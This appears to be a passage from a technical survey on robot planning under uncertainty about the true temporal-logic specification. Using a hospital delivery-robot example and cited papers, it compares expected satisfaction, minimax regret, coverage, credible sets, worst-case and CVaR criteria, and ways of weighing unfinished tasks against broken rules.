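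Shah and colleagues observed the same behaviour in a synthetic test where the three candidate formulas had probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The most likely formula required a visit to W2, which the other two prohibited. The trained agent ended every episode at W2. A run that satisfied both unlikely formulas would have scored only 0.2, so ignoring them was correct by this criterion.

An agent that maximizes expected satisfaction follows a rule, however unlikely, if doing so doesn't stop it from satisfying the others. Shah and colleagues warn in the robot-training paper that such policies can over-constrain a task. In their example, the formula for placing a bowl has probability 0.7, and the formula for placing a plate first and then the bowl has probability 0.3. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both, so the robot always does it, and would do so even if the stricter formula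 had a probability of 0.01. If the teacher only wanted the bowl, the robot gave up flexibility by placing an unnecessary plate, but expected satisfaction includes no penalty for that.

This caution was effective in the dinner-table experiment, where the robot broke a constraint in just 3 of 20,000 simulated runs. It placed the eight objects in 1,962 of the 6,720 orders that the true formula allowed.

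### Treating all violations as equally bad

Averaging requires a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) discusses an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right and adds up the theories' reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. If one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the theory with the larger numbers gets undue influence. The delivery robot would have the same problem if satisfying φ3 were worth 100 points and satisfying each of the others 1 point. Under belief A, plan d would then score 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 35 = 3.71, while plan b would still score 0.72, so the units chosen for an unlikely rule would determine the choice.

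Scoring every formula from 0 to 1 prevents this. The scale also does not depend on which plans are available. Ecoffet and Lehman test a method that lacks this property, *variance voting*, which rescales each theory according to how much its ratings of the options vary. In one of their trolley problems, adding a "doomsday" option that no one following either theory would choose changed the decision between the remaining options. With the 0-to-1 scale, giving the delivery robot a fifth plan cannot change which of plans a and b has the higher expected satisfaction.

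A common scale from 0 to 1 also assumes that breaking any rule is equally bad. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that a theory should have more influence when more is at stake for it. In their basic trolley problem, even a small probability of utilitarianism should justify diverting the trolley if enough people are on the track. Expected satisfaction ignores these stakes, so a corridor ban that protects a freshly mopped floor counts as much as an equally probable one that keeps the robot out of an operating theatre. A designer could raise the probability of the more serious rule to make the robot careful, but the sum would then no longer be the probability of satisfying the true formula. Keeping that meaning requires a separate penalty for each kind of failure.

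## Minimizing the largest regret

Maximizing expected satisfaction requires probabilities that the agent can trust. Minimax regret does without them and compares plans by how much the agent could lose, at most, through not knowing the true formula. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each candidate φ_i, find the best achievable value v_i*.
2. For each plan π and each candidate, compute the regret, v_i* − s_i(π).
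3. For each plan, take the largest of its regrets.
4. Choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

In the delivery example, the best achievable values are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.35, which gives these regrets:

| Plan | Regret under φ1 | Regret under φ2 | Regret under φ3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: direct, through the corridor | 0 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| b: detour | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
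| c: detour with check-in | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| d: corridor with check-in | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The robot therefore chooses plan b. Whichever candidate is the true formula, no other plan would satisfy it with a probability more than 0.35 higher than plan b would. Errors in the belief do not weaken this guarantee, but it fails if the true formula is not on the list.

The drawback is that the robot also ignores good evidence. If φ1 had a probability of 0.98 and the other two had 0.01 each, the robot would still take the detour. Its expected satisfaction would be 0.792, compared with 0.931 for the corridor.

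### From Savage to uncertain rewards

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as an alternative to Abraham Wald's rule of judging each option by its worst outcome. Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic" because in some problems no amount of evidence would change the choice it leads to. Regan and Boutilier (2012) write in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that Savage suggested minimax regret but did not endorse it.

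Regan and Boutilier apply the criterion to an agent that is unsure of its rewards in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action earns a numerical reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities. People find it hard to give exact numbers for every reward, so the agent starts with only a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. It looks for the policy whose largest regret, over all reward functions within those bounds, is as small as possible.

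The agent then narrows the bounds by asking whether a particular reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of that reward's current interval. Either answer halves the interval. The agent can choose its next question by picking the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's preferred method, "current solution", also considers how often the action is taken by the agent's policy and by the rival policy that causes the largest regret. If neither policy uses the action, its reward can't affect the comparison between them.

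The experiments used 20 randomly generated processes, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution questions, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was near-optimal after fewer than 50. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, so the agent had found a provably optimal policy while much of the reward function remained uncertain. Asking about the widest interval reduced the total length to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly.

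A second test involved dividing three units of computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 900 combinations of state and action. The largest regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. When the agent instead planned for the worst case and chose its questions accordingly, its questions covered just over 68%. In both tests, the answers came from a hidden reward function and were always correct. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

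### From rewards to temporal formulas

Minimax regret extends directly from uncertain rewards to uncertain formulas. If a run earns 1 for satisfying candidate formula i and 0 otherwise, the expected reward of plan π is s_i(π), and a finite list of formulas replaces the range of rewards. No published work seems to compute minimax regret over candidate temporal formulas. Shah and colleagues' "minimum regret" criterion minimizes expected regret rather than the largest regret.

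The same approach to questions works here. In the delivery example, plan b's largest regret comes from φ3, the check-in rule, so suppose the robot asks whether it has to check in before delivering. If the answer is yes, only φ3 remains, and plan d has no regret. If the answer is no, plan b's largest regret is 0.15. Asking about the corridor gives a weaker guarantee, because if the corridor is allowed, φ1 and φ3 remain and every plan has a largest regret of at least 0.35.

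The robot therefore asks about check-in, although φ3 is the least likely candidate. Under belief A, an agent that maximizes expected satisfaction would instead ask about the corridor, because that question would raise its expected satisfaction from 0.72 to 0.81, while the check-in question would raise it only to 0.755.

### Choosing a plan at random

Mixing plans never improves on the highest expected satisfaction, but it can reduce the largest regret. If the robot takes plan b three times in four and plan d otherwise, its regrets are

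- φ1: 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.2625,
- φ2: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2,
- φ3: 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.2625.

The largest regret falls from 0.35 to 0.2625, the lowest value that any mixture of b and d can reach. Adding plan a in about 6% of runs lowers it to 0.258. More generally, according to Oh and Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), an agent that minimizes its largest regret can restrict its random choice to policies that are each optimal for some possible reward function. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) shows that minimizing the largest regret can require a random choice even if every environment that the agent considers possible is deterministic.

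The mixture hedges only across runs, because each run follows either plan b or plan d. If φ3 is the true formula, any run that follows plan b is certain to fail. If φ2 is the true formula, the robot enters the forbidden corridor in a quarter of its runs, which it would never do under plan b alone. Plan c, by contrast, hedges within each run, because a successful run satisfies all three candidate formulas.

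The mixture makes more sense when the robot acts many times under the same uncertainty. Over thousands of deliveries, a fleet's results would come close to the averages. For a single delivery, the benefit exists only before the draw. If the draw selects plan d, the robot's largest regret is 0.8, and if it applied the criterion again, it would draw again. Under belief A, the mixture of b and d also lowers expected satisfaction from 0.72 to about 0.60.

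### Impossible rules and unlikely ones

Suppose the robot's list includes a fourth candidate formula, which requires a signature from an office on a floor the robot cannot reach. Every plan satisfies this formula with probability 0, so its best achievable value is 0 and every plan has zero regret under it. The formula therefore doesn't change any plan's largest regret, and the robot still chooses plan b. An agent that maximizes worst-case satisfaction would have no basis for choosing among the plans, because the impossible formula makes every plan's worst case 0.

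The same mechanism limits the influence of rules that are merely hard to satisfy. A candidate's regret cannot exceed its best achievable value, so the regret for φ3 is at most 0.35. If all the candidates had the same best achievable value, minimax regret and worst-case satisfaction would select the same plan.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same point about infrastructure. If one scenario is disastrous whatever the planner does, a rule based on the worst cost selects an option based on tiny differences within that scenario. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The option with the lowest worst-case cost had an average cost of 0.3429, compared with 0.3286 for the minimax-regret option. Minimax regret achieved this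 small gain without using the probabilities.

An unlikely rule that is easy to satisfy has the opposite effect. Suppose the fourth candidate is F checkin, which only requires a visit to the desk, and plans c and d always reach it before the battery fails. Plans a and b skip the desk, so each has a regret of 1 under this candidate. The robot switches to plan c, whose largest regret is 0.65, even if the new candidate has a probability of one in a million. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. If an agent gets its list of formulas from a parser, its choice of plan can depend on where the list stops.

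*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) offers a compromise that gives less weight to regret from less credible possibilities. The delivery robot could multiply each regret by the candidate's probability before taking the largest. Under belief A, it would still choose plan b, whose largest weighted regret is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for plan a. Under belief B, it would choose plan a, whose largest weighted regret is 0.056, compared with 0.135 for plan b. Duplicate formulas don't affect ordinary minimax regret, but they would matter again with this weighting. If two equivalent formulas split a rule's probability equally, each produces half the weighted regret, and taking the largest does not add the halves together.

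### How an unused plan can change the choice

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that an option the agent does not choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose a second check-in desk opens inside the corridor. The robot can now check in on the direct route and lose little battery, which gives it a fifth plan, e, with satisfaction probabilities (0.9, 0, 0.9). This raises the best achievable value for φ3 from 0.35 to 0.9, so plans a to d each have 0.55 more regret under φ3 than before. The largest regrets become:

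| Plan | Before plan e | After plan e |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| d | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| e | – | 0.8 |

If the robot has to pick a single plan, it switches from plan b to plan c, not to plan e. Under belief A, the switch lowers its expected satisfaction from 0.72 to 0.30. An agent that maximizes expected satisfaction would stay with plan b, because plan e reaches only 0.63.

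Plan c is hard to defend here. If the robot applied minimax regret to two plans at a time, c would lose to a, b and e. A coin toss between b and e would satisfy the three candidates with probabilities 0.85, 0.4 and 0.45, all higher than plan c's 0.3, so no belief makes plan c the best of the five. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example, in which no probabilities over the scenarios would justify the minimax-regret option. They also construct three options where, when the planner compares them in pairs, each beats one of the others and loses to the other.

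Letting the robot mix plans removes the problem in this case. It would use plan b in about 47% of runs, plan e in the rest, and plan c in none, for a largest regret of 0.42. But mixing doesn't always remove the problem, because a plan the robot never uses can still change the proportions of the mixture.

This dependence also makes manipulation possible. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in one scenario, adding a suitably designed option can make it the minimax-regret choice. This matters when firms propose the options, and Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret to decide which network projects to start. Satisfaction probabilities limit such manipulation because they cannot exceed 1. For example, no additional plan could make plan a beat plan b. Whatever plan is added, plan a has a regret of at least 0.8 under φ2, while plan b's regret is at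 most 0.2 under φ1 and φ2 and equals plan a's under φ3.

*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that worst-case satisfaction does not have this problem, since adding or removing options leaves the order of the others unchanged. Rules based on regret cannot be fixed without losing what distinguishes them. Anderson and Zachary show that if a rule depends continuously on the regrets, never favours higher regret and is unaffected by other options, it is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. In the delivery problem, that means maximizing expected satisfaction for some belief.

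Defenders of minimax regret accept the dependence but deny that it is a fault. Manski argues that it matters only if it makes the agent worse off, and that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other available option is at least as good in every case and better in some. This is true of plan c among the five single plans. It would not be true if the robot could toss a coin to choose between plans, so the reply is more convincing when mixtures are available.

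The other reply is that only certain unused plans can have this effect. Minimax regret satisfies an axiom due to the economist Jörg Stoye, under which a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out decoys, inferior options that make a similar one look attractive. A sixth plan with probabilities (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) would not raise the best achievable value in any scenario, so it could affect the decision only if the robot chose it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps a version of this weaker axiom in its theory of minimax regret for decisions that use new data.

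On this view, plan e matters because it provides information. Before the second desk opened, the robot had almost no chance of satisfying the check-in rule, so it gave up little by ignoring it. Afterwards, ignoring the rule means giving up a 90% chance of success. This explains why the robot should reconsider plan b if the check-in rule might be true, but not why it should settle on plan c.

### Regret about an unknown map

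Papers on temporal logic also use "regret" for other losses. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), the agent knows its formula but not how its actions affect the world, and regret is what it loses over many episodes while it learns. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) takes the largest regret over possible models of the world, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes it over training levels. In the 2025 paper, an adversary selects levels where the agent does badly, which tends to expose an agent that has learned a proxy for the intended goal.

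Uncertainty about the rule is most easily confused with the case of a robot that knows its LTL formula but has an incomplete map. *To Explore or Not to Explore* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has to reach a region by the shortest path. A wall may block a shortcut, and the robot can find out only by going there. If the shortcut is open, using it saves 7 units of distance compared with the safe route. If it is blocked, the visit adds 2 units. A robot that minimizes its largest regret checks the shortcut, because checking risks a regret of 2 and not checking risks a regret of 7, whereas a robot that minimizes its worst-case distance never checks.

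In their larger example, a robot has to collect an extinguisher before it reaches a fire, written as (¬fire U extinguisher) ∧ F fire. It first drives to a square to see whether a neighbouring building has a door. *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots that know one certain location and several possible locations for each resource.

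In Zhao and colleagues' model, every strategy the robot considers satisfies the formula on every possible map, so regret measures extra distance and the robot never risks breaking a rule. In the delivery example, regret measures how much lower the chance of satisfying the true formula is, and plan b may break the check-in rule on every delivery.

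## Satisfying many candidate formulas at once

Under belief A, the delivery robot chooses plan b whether it maximizes expected satisfaction or minimizes its largest regret. If the check-in rule is real, plan b fails in every run. A more cautious robot looks for behaviour that satisfies several or all of the candidate formulas in the same run. Its approach can range in strictness from counting the candidates it satisfies to planning for the worst one.

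### Counting satisfied formulas

Maximum coverage is the least strict of these criteria. It ignores the probabilities and adds up the satisfaction probabilities of a plan:

C(π) = Σ s_i(π), summed over all candidates i.

Maximum coverage chooses the plan whose runs satisfy the most candidates on average. The totals for plans a to d are 0.95, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.7, so the robot chooses plan b whatever probabilities it assigns to the candidates. Dividing a plan's total by the number of candidates gives its expected satisfaction for an agent that considers them all equally likely. The choice can be strange when some candidates are much more likely than others. In the synthetic test by Shah and colleagues where maximizing expected satisfaction favoured the formula with probability 0.8, maximum coverage favoured the two unlikely formulas.

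Shah and colleagues recommend the criterion when the formulas come from different experts, because the aim is then to satisfy the largest set of rules that have something in common. But even with equal weights, the chosen plan may never satisfy one expert's rule. If three experts had each stated one of the three delivery rules, plan b would have the highest total, but it would never satisfy the expert who wants the robot to check in.

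The total also depends on how often a rule appears in the list. If a parser returned the check-in rule in four equivalent wordings, plan b's total would still be 1.6, but plan c's would be 1.8 and plan d's 1.75. The robot would then visit the desk, even though it had no new information about the rule. If two candidates contradict each other and each appears once, adding a duplicate of either one decides between them.

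Merging equivalent formulas solves this problem if the formulas are guesses about one rule. If they are requests from different experts, merging is wrong, because four experts who independently ask for a check-in would count as one. To give each expert equal weight, the robot can keep one entry per expert or maximize expected satisfaction with P set to the share of experts who asked for each rule.

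### Two versions of the credible set

A *credible set* contains the most likely candidates, taken in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. Under belief A, it contains only φ1 if δ is 0.5, φ1 and φ2 if δ is 0.3, and all three formulas if δ is 0.05.

Shah and colleagues call their version "chance constrained". After choosing the set, their robot adds up the scores of the formulas in it, weighted by probability, as it would for the whole belief. The aim is to save computation, as with acting on the most likely formula. But δ only determines which formulas are in the set, and doesn't limit how often the robot breaks the true one. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the rule requires the plate before the fork, and a 0.4 probability that it requires the fork before the plate. If δ is 0.1, the set contains both formulas. The robot gets the highest score by always starting with the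 plate, so its chance of breaking the true rule is 0.4, which is four times δ.

A stricter version requires each run to satisfy every formula in the set. The agent then maximizes

q(π) = Pr(a run under plan π satisfies every formula in the credible set).

A run can violate the true formula only if that formula is outside the set, which has a probability of at most δ, or if the run fails to satisfy the whole set, which has a probability of 1 − q. The chance of failing the true formula is therefore at most δ + (1 − q). Under belief A, the two versions compare as follows:

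| δ | Formulas in the set | Choice, weighted scores | Choice, all together | q | Bound on failure | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | φ1 | a | a | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | φ1, φ2 | b | b | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | φ1, φ2, φ3 | b | c | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

The last three columns refer to the strict version. Its chance of failure is highest when δ is lowest, because the set is then largest and hardest to satisfy. A small δ is useful only if the robot can satisfy the whole set with high probability. When some plan is certain to satisfy the whole set, the two versions agree.

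Neither version limits the chance of failure to δ. For δ = 0.05, no plan here could meet such a limit, since even plan b, which fails least often, fails the true formula with probability 0.28. In the strict version, lowering δ from just above 0.1 to just below it forces the robot to include φ3 and switch from plan b to plan c, which reduces its expected satisfaction from 0.72 to 0.30. A tiny error in the probability of φ3 could have the same effect.

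### Planning for the worst candidate

A robot that maximizes *worst-case satisfaction* compares plans by their lowest satisfaction probability:

W(π) = min over i of s_i(π).

Plans a, b and d each have a value of 0, because each is certain to fail at least one candidate. Plan c has a value of 0.3, so the robot chooses it under both beliefs. Choosing at random between plans doesn't help. If φ2 gets a weight of 1/4 and φ3 a weight of 3/4, the weighted averages for plans a to d are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2625. No mixture can average more than 0.3, so none can score above 0.3 on both formulas.

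Worst-case satisfaction is less demanding than satisfying all the candidates together, because each candidate is evaluated separately. A robot that never drops anything and tosses a fair coin to decide whether the plate or the fork goes first has a worst-case satisfaction of 0.5, even though every run breaks one of the rules.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) criticizes worst-case planning for robots that infer a reward function from demonstrations. A robot that plans for the worst possible reward function may avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, while one that considers only average rewards may take too many risks. The paper proposes conditional value at risk, a criterion from finance that falls between the two.

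To apply it to candidate formulas, the robot sorts the candidates from the lowest satisfaction probability to the highest. It takes them in that order until their probabilities under the belief add up to α, using only part of the last one if necessary, and averages their satisfaction probabilities. For plan b under belief A and α = 0.16, the worst share consists of φ3, with probability 0.1 and satisfaction probability 0, and another 0.06 with satisfaction probability 0.8. The average is

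(0.1 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.8) / 0.16 = 0.3.

Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which handles lists of candidates without any sorting (their α is 1 minus the one here):

CVaR_α(π) = max over σ of [σ − (1/α) · Σ P(φ_i) · max(0, σ − s_i(π))].

At α = 1, this is expected satisfaction. When α is no larger than the smallest probability in the belief, it is worst-case satisfaction. Plan c has a value of 0.3 for every α, so under belief A the robot chooses plan c when α is below 0.16 and plan b when α is above it. Under belief B, as α rises, the robot switches from c to b at about 0.048 and from b to a at about 0.47. Unlike with worst-case satisfaction, the robot therefore gives up less for the same caution when the evidence for the plain delivery rule is stronger.

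The older measure *value at risk* is the level that a plan reaches under all but the worst share α of the belief. For plan b under belief A and α = 0.1, value at risk is 0.8, even though the plan has no chance of satisfying φ3. Conditional value at risk is 0 in the same case.

The method of Brown and colleagues also lets a designer mix the two aims by maximizing λ times the expected value plus 1 − λ times the conditional value at risk. In the delivery example, with belief A and α = 0.1, the robot switches from plan c to plan b when λ passes about 0.42.

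One test of the mixture involved a factory that has to decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. The policy with the best average reward over 2,000 sampled reward functions never replaced parts. The policy that considered only the worst 1% of the belief always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Mixed policies gave up a little average reward for much better results in the bad cases.

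In another test, the robot saw one demonstration that stayed on white cells, and had to navigate from a part of the grid that the demonstration did not cover. With λ = 0, a policy that maximized reward in the worst 5% of the belief still took a shortcut through a red cell, because a longer route over white cells might also earn little reward. When Brown and colleagues measured reward relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoided all red cells. The choice of measure also matters in the delivery example. If the robot averages its worst regrets, v_i* − s_i(π), instead of its worst satisfaction probabilities, it chooses plan b under belief A for every α.

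*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions. The methods in both papers protect against unfavorable reward functions rather than unlucky runs. Likewise, plan c's value of 0.3 reflects protection against an unfavorable rule, not a flat battery.

### Why stronger formulas are the safe direction

One formula is *stronger* than another if it implies the other, so a robot that satisfies a formula stronger than the true one also satisfies the true one. A robot is therefore less likely to break the rule if it overestimates the rule's strength than if it underestimates it. It breaks no rule by avoiding the corridor unnecessarily, but it may break one in every run if it wrongly thinks the corridor is allowed.

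Adding a condition to a formula can make it weaker. G(alarm → stop) requires the robot to stop at every alarm, while G((alarm ∧ smoke) → stop) requires it to stop only if there is also smoke. To compare the strength of two formulas, an agent therefore has to check whether one logically implies the other instead of counting conditions.

Joining all the candidates with "and" gives a formula that implies each of them. In the delivery example, φ2 ∧ φ3 is enough, because φ2 and φ3 each imply φ1. The combined formula is not on the robot's list, so a robot that plans for it follows a rule it assigns probability 0.

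The dinner-table experiment provides some evidence that this works. With δ = 0.3, Shah and colleagues' credible set contained the three most likely formulas but not the true one, which ranked fourth. The robot still broke an ordering constraint in only 13 of 20,000 simulated runs, presumably because the three formulas together covered the true ordering constraints.

### Requirements missing from every candidate

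As the dinner-table case suggests, a robot can satisfy a true formula that is not on its list of candidates, as long as the candidates together imply it. For example, if the true rule for the delivery robot were φ2 ∧ φ3, plan c would satisfy it with probability 0.3 and the other three plans never would.

If the candidates together don't imply the true formula, some trace satisfies all of them and still violates it. Suppose the building also has a rule, which none of the candidates mentions, that robots must never stop in front of the fire door. One version of plan c might recharge in front of the door and another beside the desk. If both have the same satisfaction probabilities for φ1, φ2 and φ3, every criterion that depends only on these probabilities ranks them equally. Planning for the worst candidate doesn't help, because the fire-door rule isn't one of the candidates.

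Brown and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that their method does not guarantee safety because it protects only against the agent's uncertainty over what it has learned about the demonstrator's rewards. A designer who suspects that the list is incomplete could reserve a probability ε for unlisted rules. The bound for the strict credible set would then rise to δ + ε + (1 − q). This bound would better account for the risk of unlisted rules, but the robot still would not know which plan avoids the fire door.

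A confident belief does not guarantee a good list of candidate formulas. In a simulation for their robot-training paper, Shah and colleagues compared learning from demonstrations alone with learning that also used a teacher's verdicts on selected runs. The two methods produced about equally confident beliefs, but those from demonstrations alone were less similar to the true formula. One explanation they offer is that repeated, identical demonstrations give a high probability to formulas with too many constraints.

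### The cost of following needless rules

Satisfying every candidate is sufficient for satisfying the true one, but it may not be necessary. *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications*, a workshop abstract that presents the four PUnS criteria, illustrates this with a vehicle stopped on a two-lane road. A driver can safely cross the solid centre line to pass it, but doing so is against the rules. A driver who satisfies every rule that might matter has to wait behind the vehicle.

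The main objection to hedging between formulas is that each additional candidate can only reduce the number of runs that satisfy all of them. In the dinner-table task, five objects don't have to be stacked. Two needless ordering rules, each for a separate pair of those five, would reduce the permitted orders from 6,720 to 1,680. In simulation, the robot used 4,882 different orders when it planned with the three most likely formulas, compared with 1,962 when it planned with all 25.

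Lost freedom matters when something goes wrong. Shah and colleagues report that when an object was hidden from view, their robot placed the other objects first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear. If the robot had to follow a needless rule that the plate comes before the fork, it couldn't place the fork while the plate was hidden. The other criteria, like expected satisfaction, don't penalize lost freedom. Using a credible set reduces the problem by dropping unlikely formulas, but the robot may then violate one that turns out to be correct.

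### When the candidates contradict each other

Suppose the delivery robot's candidate formulas include F deliver ∧ G ¬corridor and F deliver ∧ F corridor, the second because it may have to inspect the corridor on its way. No run can satisfy both, so if a strict credible set contains both, every plan has a value of 0 and the robot has no basis for choosing. Research on conflicting specifications offers several ways to choose a plan in such cases, though most of it assumes that the robot knows its rules and cannot follow them all.

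One way is to satisfy the most valuable set of formulas that a single run can satisfy. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each formula a reward and looks for the trace whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. In the paper's rescue mission, saving each of three captured units earns 10 points and bringing each vehicle home earns 1. The robots cannot save all three units, so the best plan saves two and sacrifices a vehicle. If the world is deterministic, as the paper's model assumes, this method maximizes expected satisfaction when rewards are proportional to the candidates' probabilities and maximizes coverage when rewards are equal, so those two criteria already include this repair.

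Another way is to rank the formulas. Tůmová and colleagues show that a reward of 2^(n−i) for formula i out of n makes each formula worth more than all the later ones combined. With three formulas, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1. These rewards may not preserve the ranking when a plan's outcome is uncertain. In the delivery example, with φ1 ranked first, plan a earns 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 on average and plan b earns 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The robot would choose plan b, although plan a is more likely to satisfy φ1. To follow a strict ranking, it has to maximize the probability of satisfying the first formula and use the next one only to break ties.

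Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, put their aims in strict order. Their robot first maximizes the probability of completing its task, then maximizes its progress if it cannot complete the task, and finally keeps costs low. If it has to check every office in a building and some doors are closed, it checks as many offices as it can. They measure progress by how close the robot is to an accepting state of the task's automaton. This works for closed doors but not for contradictory candidates joined into one formula, because the automaton then has no accepting state to approach. The robot would have to track its progress on each candidate separately.

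A robot can also violate a rule by degrees. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide the requirements into hard ones, which the controller has to satisfy, and soft ones, which it may relax. If the controller cannot satisfy a soft rule G p, it tries to make p true from some point on or, if that is also impossible, infinitely often. Each relaxation is itself an LTL formula, so the designer can see what the controller guarantees. These distinctions are useful for a patrol that never ends, but for a delivery that ends, both relaxations only require p to be true at the last step, so a robot that drove through the corridor and left it would satisfy them.

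Dividing a belief this way could still be useful. Both contradictory candidates imply F deliver, so it can be the hard requirement, and the robot only has to choose what to do about the corridor.

Other methods let a designer set the penalty for a violation. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) derives it from penalties that the user assigns to basic statements. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a scheme that sorts safety rules into priority levels and gives each rule a weight. The planner in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) chooses which safety rules to break when it cannot reach the goal otherwise. In one example, a self-driving golf cart overtakes a stalled vehicle and then returns to its lane.

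The golf cart breaks a rule that certainly applies, because reaching the goal matters more. A robot with contradictory candidates, by contrast, assumes that only one of them is the true formula. Breaking the less likely one may do no harm, or it may mean failing the whole task. If the robot uses probabilities as priorities, it treats an unlikely rule as unimportant.

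## Weighing an unfinished task against a broken rule

If the corridor is off limits, a robot that follows plan a and one that never leaves its charging station both satisfy the true formula with probability 0. A hospital might consider the first robot far worse because it breaks the ban on every run, but a recipient waiting for medicine might prefer that robot.

The dinner-table experiment by Shah and colleagues gives little guidance on this choice, because every failed run broke a constraint. For every criterion they tested, successes and violations add up to the total number of runs, so no run ended with the table half set.

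### Goals and prohibitions

A planner can separate the two failures by splitting each candidate formula into a *goal part*, which covers what must happen, and a *prohibition part*, which covers what must not. The split is clear-cut when the formula joins a co-safe formula and a safe one with "and". In φ2, F deliver is the goal part and G ¬corridor is the prohibition part. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) notes that a formula is safe exactly when its negation is co-safe. Breaking G ¬corridor therefore means satisfying F corridor, and a planner can compute the probability of that the same way it computes the probability of a delivery.

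Ordering rules mix the two parts. φ3 contains ¬deliver U checkin, which belongs to the co-safe grammar, so a planner that sorted formulas by grammar would treat all of φ3 as a goal. It would then count a delivery without check-in as an unfinished task, although no later action can repair it. Under the ordering rule, the robot must check in at some point and must not deliver before then. The second requirement alone is a "weak until", ¬deliver W checkin, which is safe and which a robot also satisfies by never checking in and never delivering. Any delivery that satisfies this formula requires a check-in, so φ3 is equivalent to F deliver ∧ (¬deliver W checkin). All three candidates then have the same goal part and differ only in what they prohibit.

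A planner that must satisfy several formulas should join them into one before splitting it into parts. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) gives an example in a probabilistic relative of LTL. One rule requires a to hold until b does, and the other requires a without b to hold until neither does. No run can satisfy both. But a run in which a stays true and b stays false forever breaks neither rule's prohibition part, so a planner that checked only those parts would miss the contradiction.

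### Two numbers for each plan

Each plan's delivery probability is now the same whichever candidate is true, but its chance of breaking the true prohibition depends on the belief. Plan a always enters the corridor, which breaks the rule if φ2 is true. It also delivers without check-in 95 times in 100, which breaks the rule if φ3 is true. Under belief A, its chance of breaking the true rule is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.395.

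| Plan | Delivery | Violation, belief A | Violation, belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: direct, through the corridor | 0.95 | 0.395 | 0.0985 |
| b: detour | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| c: detour with check-in | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| d: corridor with check-in | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan b delivers more often than plan d and breaks the true rule less often under both beliefs, which rules out d. The random mixture of b and d that lowered the largest regret also looks worse than b alone on these measures. Under belief A, following d instead of b in a quarter of runs lowers the chance of delivery from 0.8 to about 0.69 and raises the chance of a violation from 0.08 to 0.135.

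### Putting a price on a broken rule

Let a delivery be worth 1 and let a broken rule cost L, whether or not the parcel arrives. The value of plan π is

D(π) − L · R(π),

where D is the delivery probability and R is the chance of breaking the true prohibition. Under belief A, plan a has the highest value when L is below 0.476, plan b when L is between 0.476 and 6.25, and plan c above that. Under belief B, the switches come at about 2.0 and 20.8.

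Each threshold is the number of deliveries gained per added violation when the robot switches plans. Under belief A, moving from plan c to plan b adds 0.5 deliveries and 0.08 violations per run, or 6.25 deliveries per violation. Moving from plan b to plan a adds 0.15 deliveries and 0.315 violations, or less than half a delivery per violation. The robot should make a switch only if it gains more than L deliveries per added violation.

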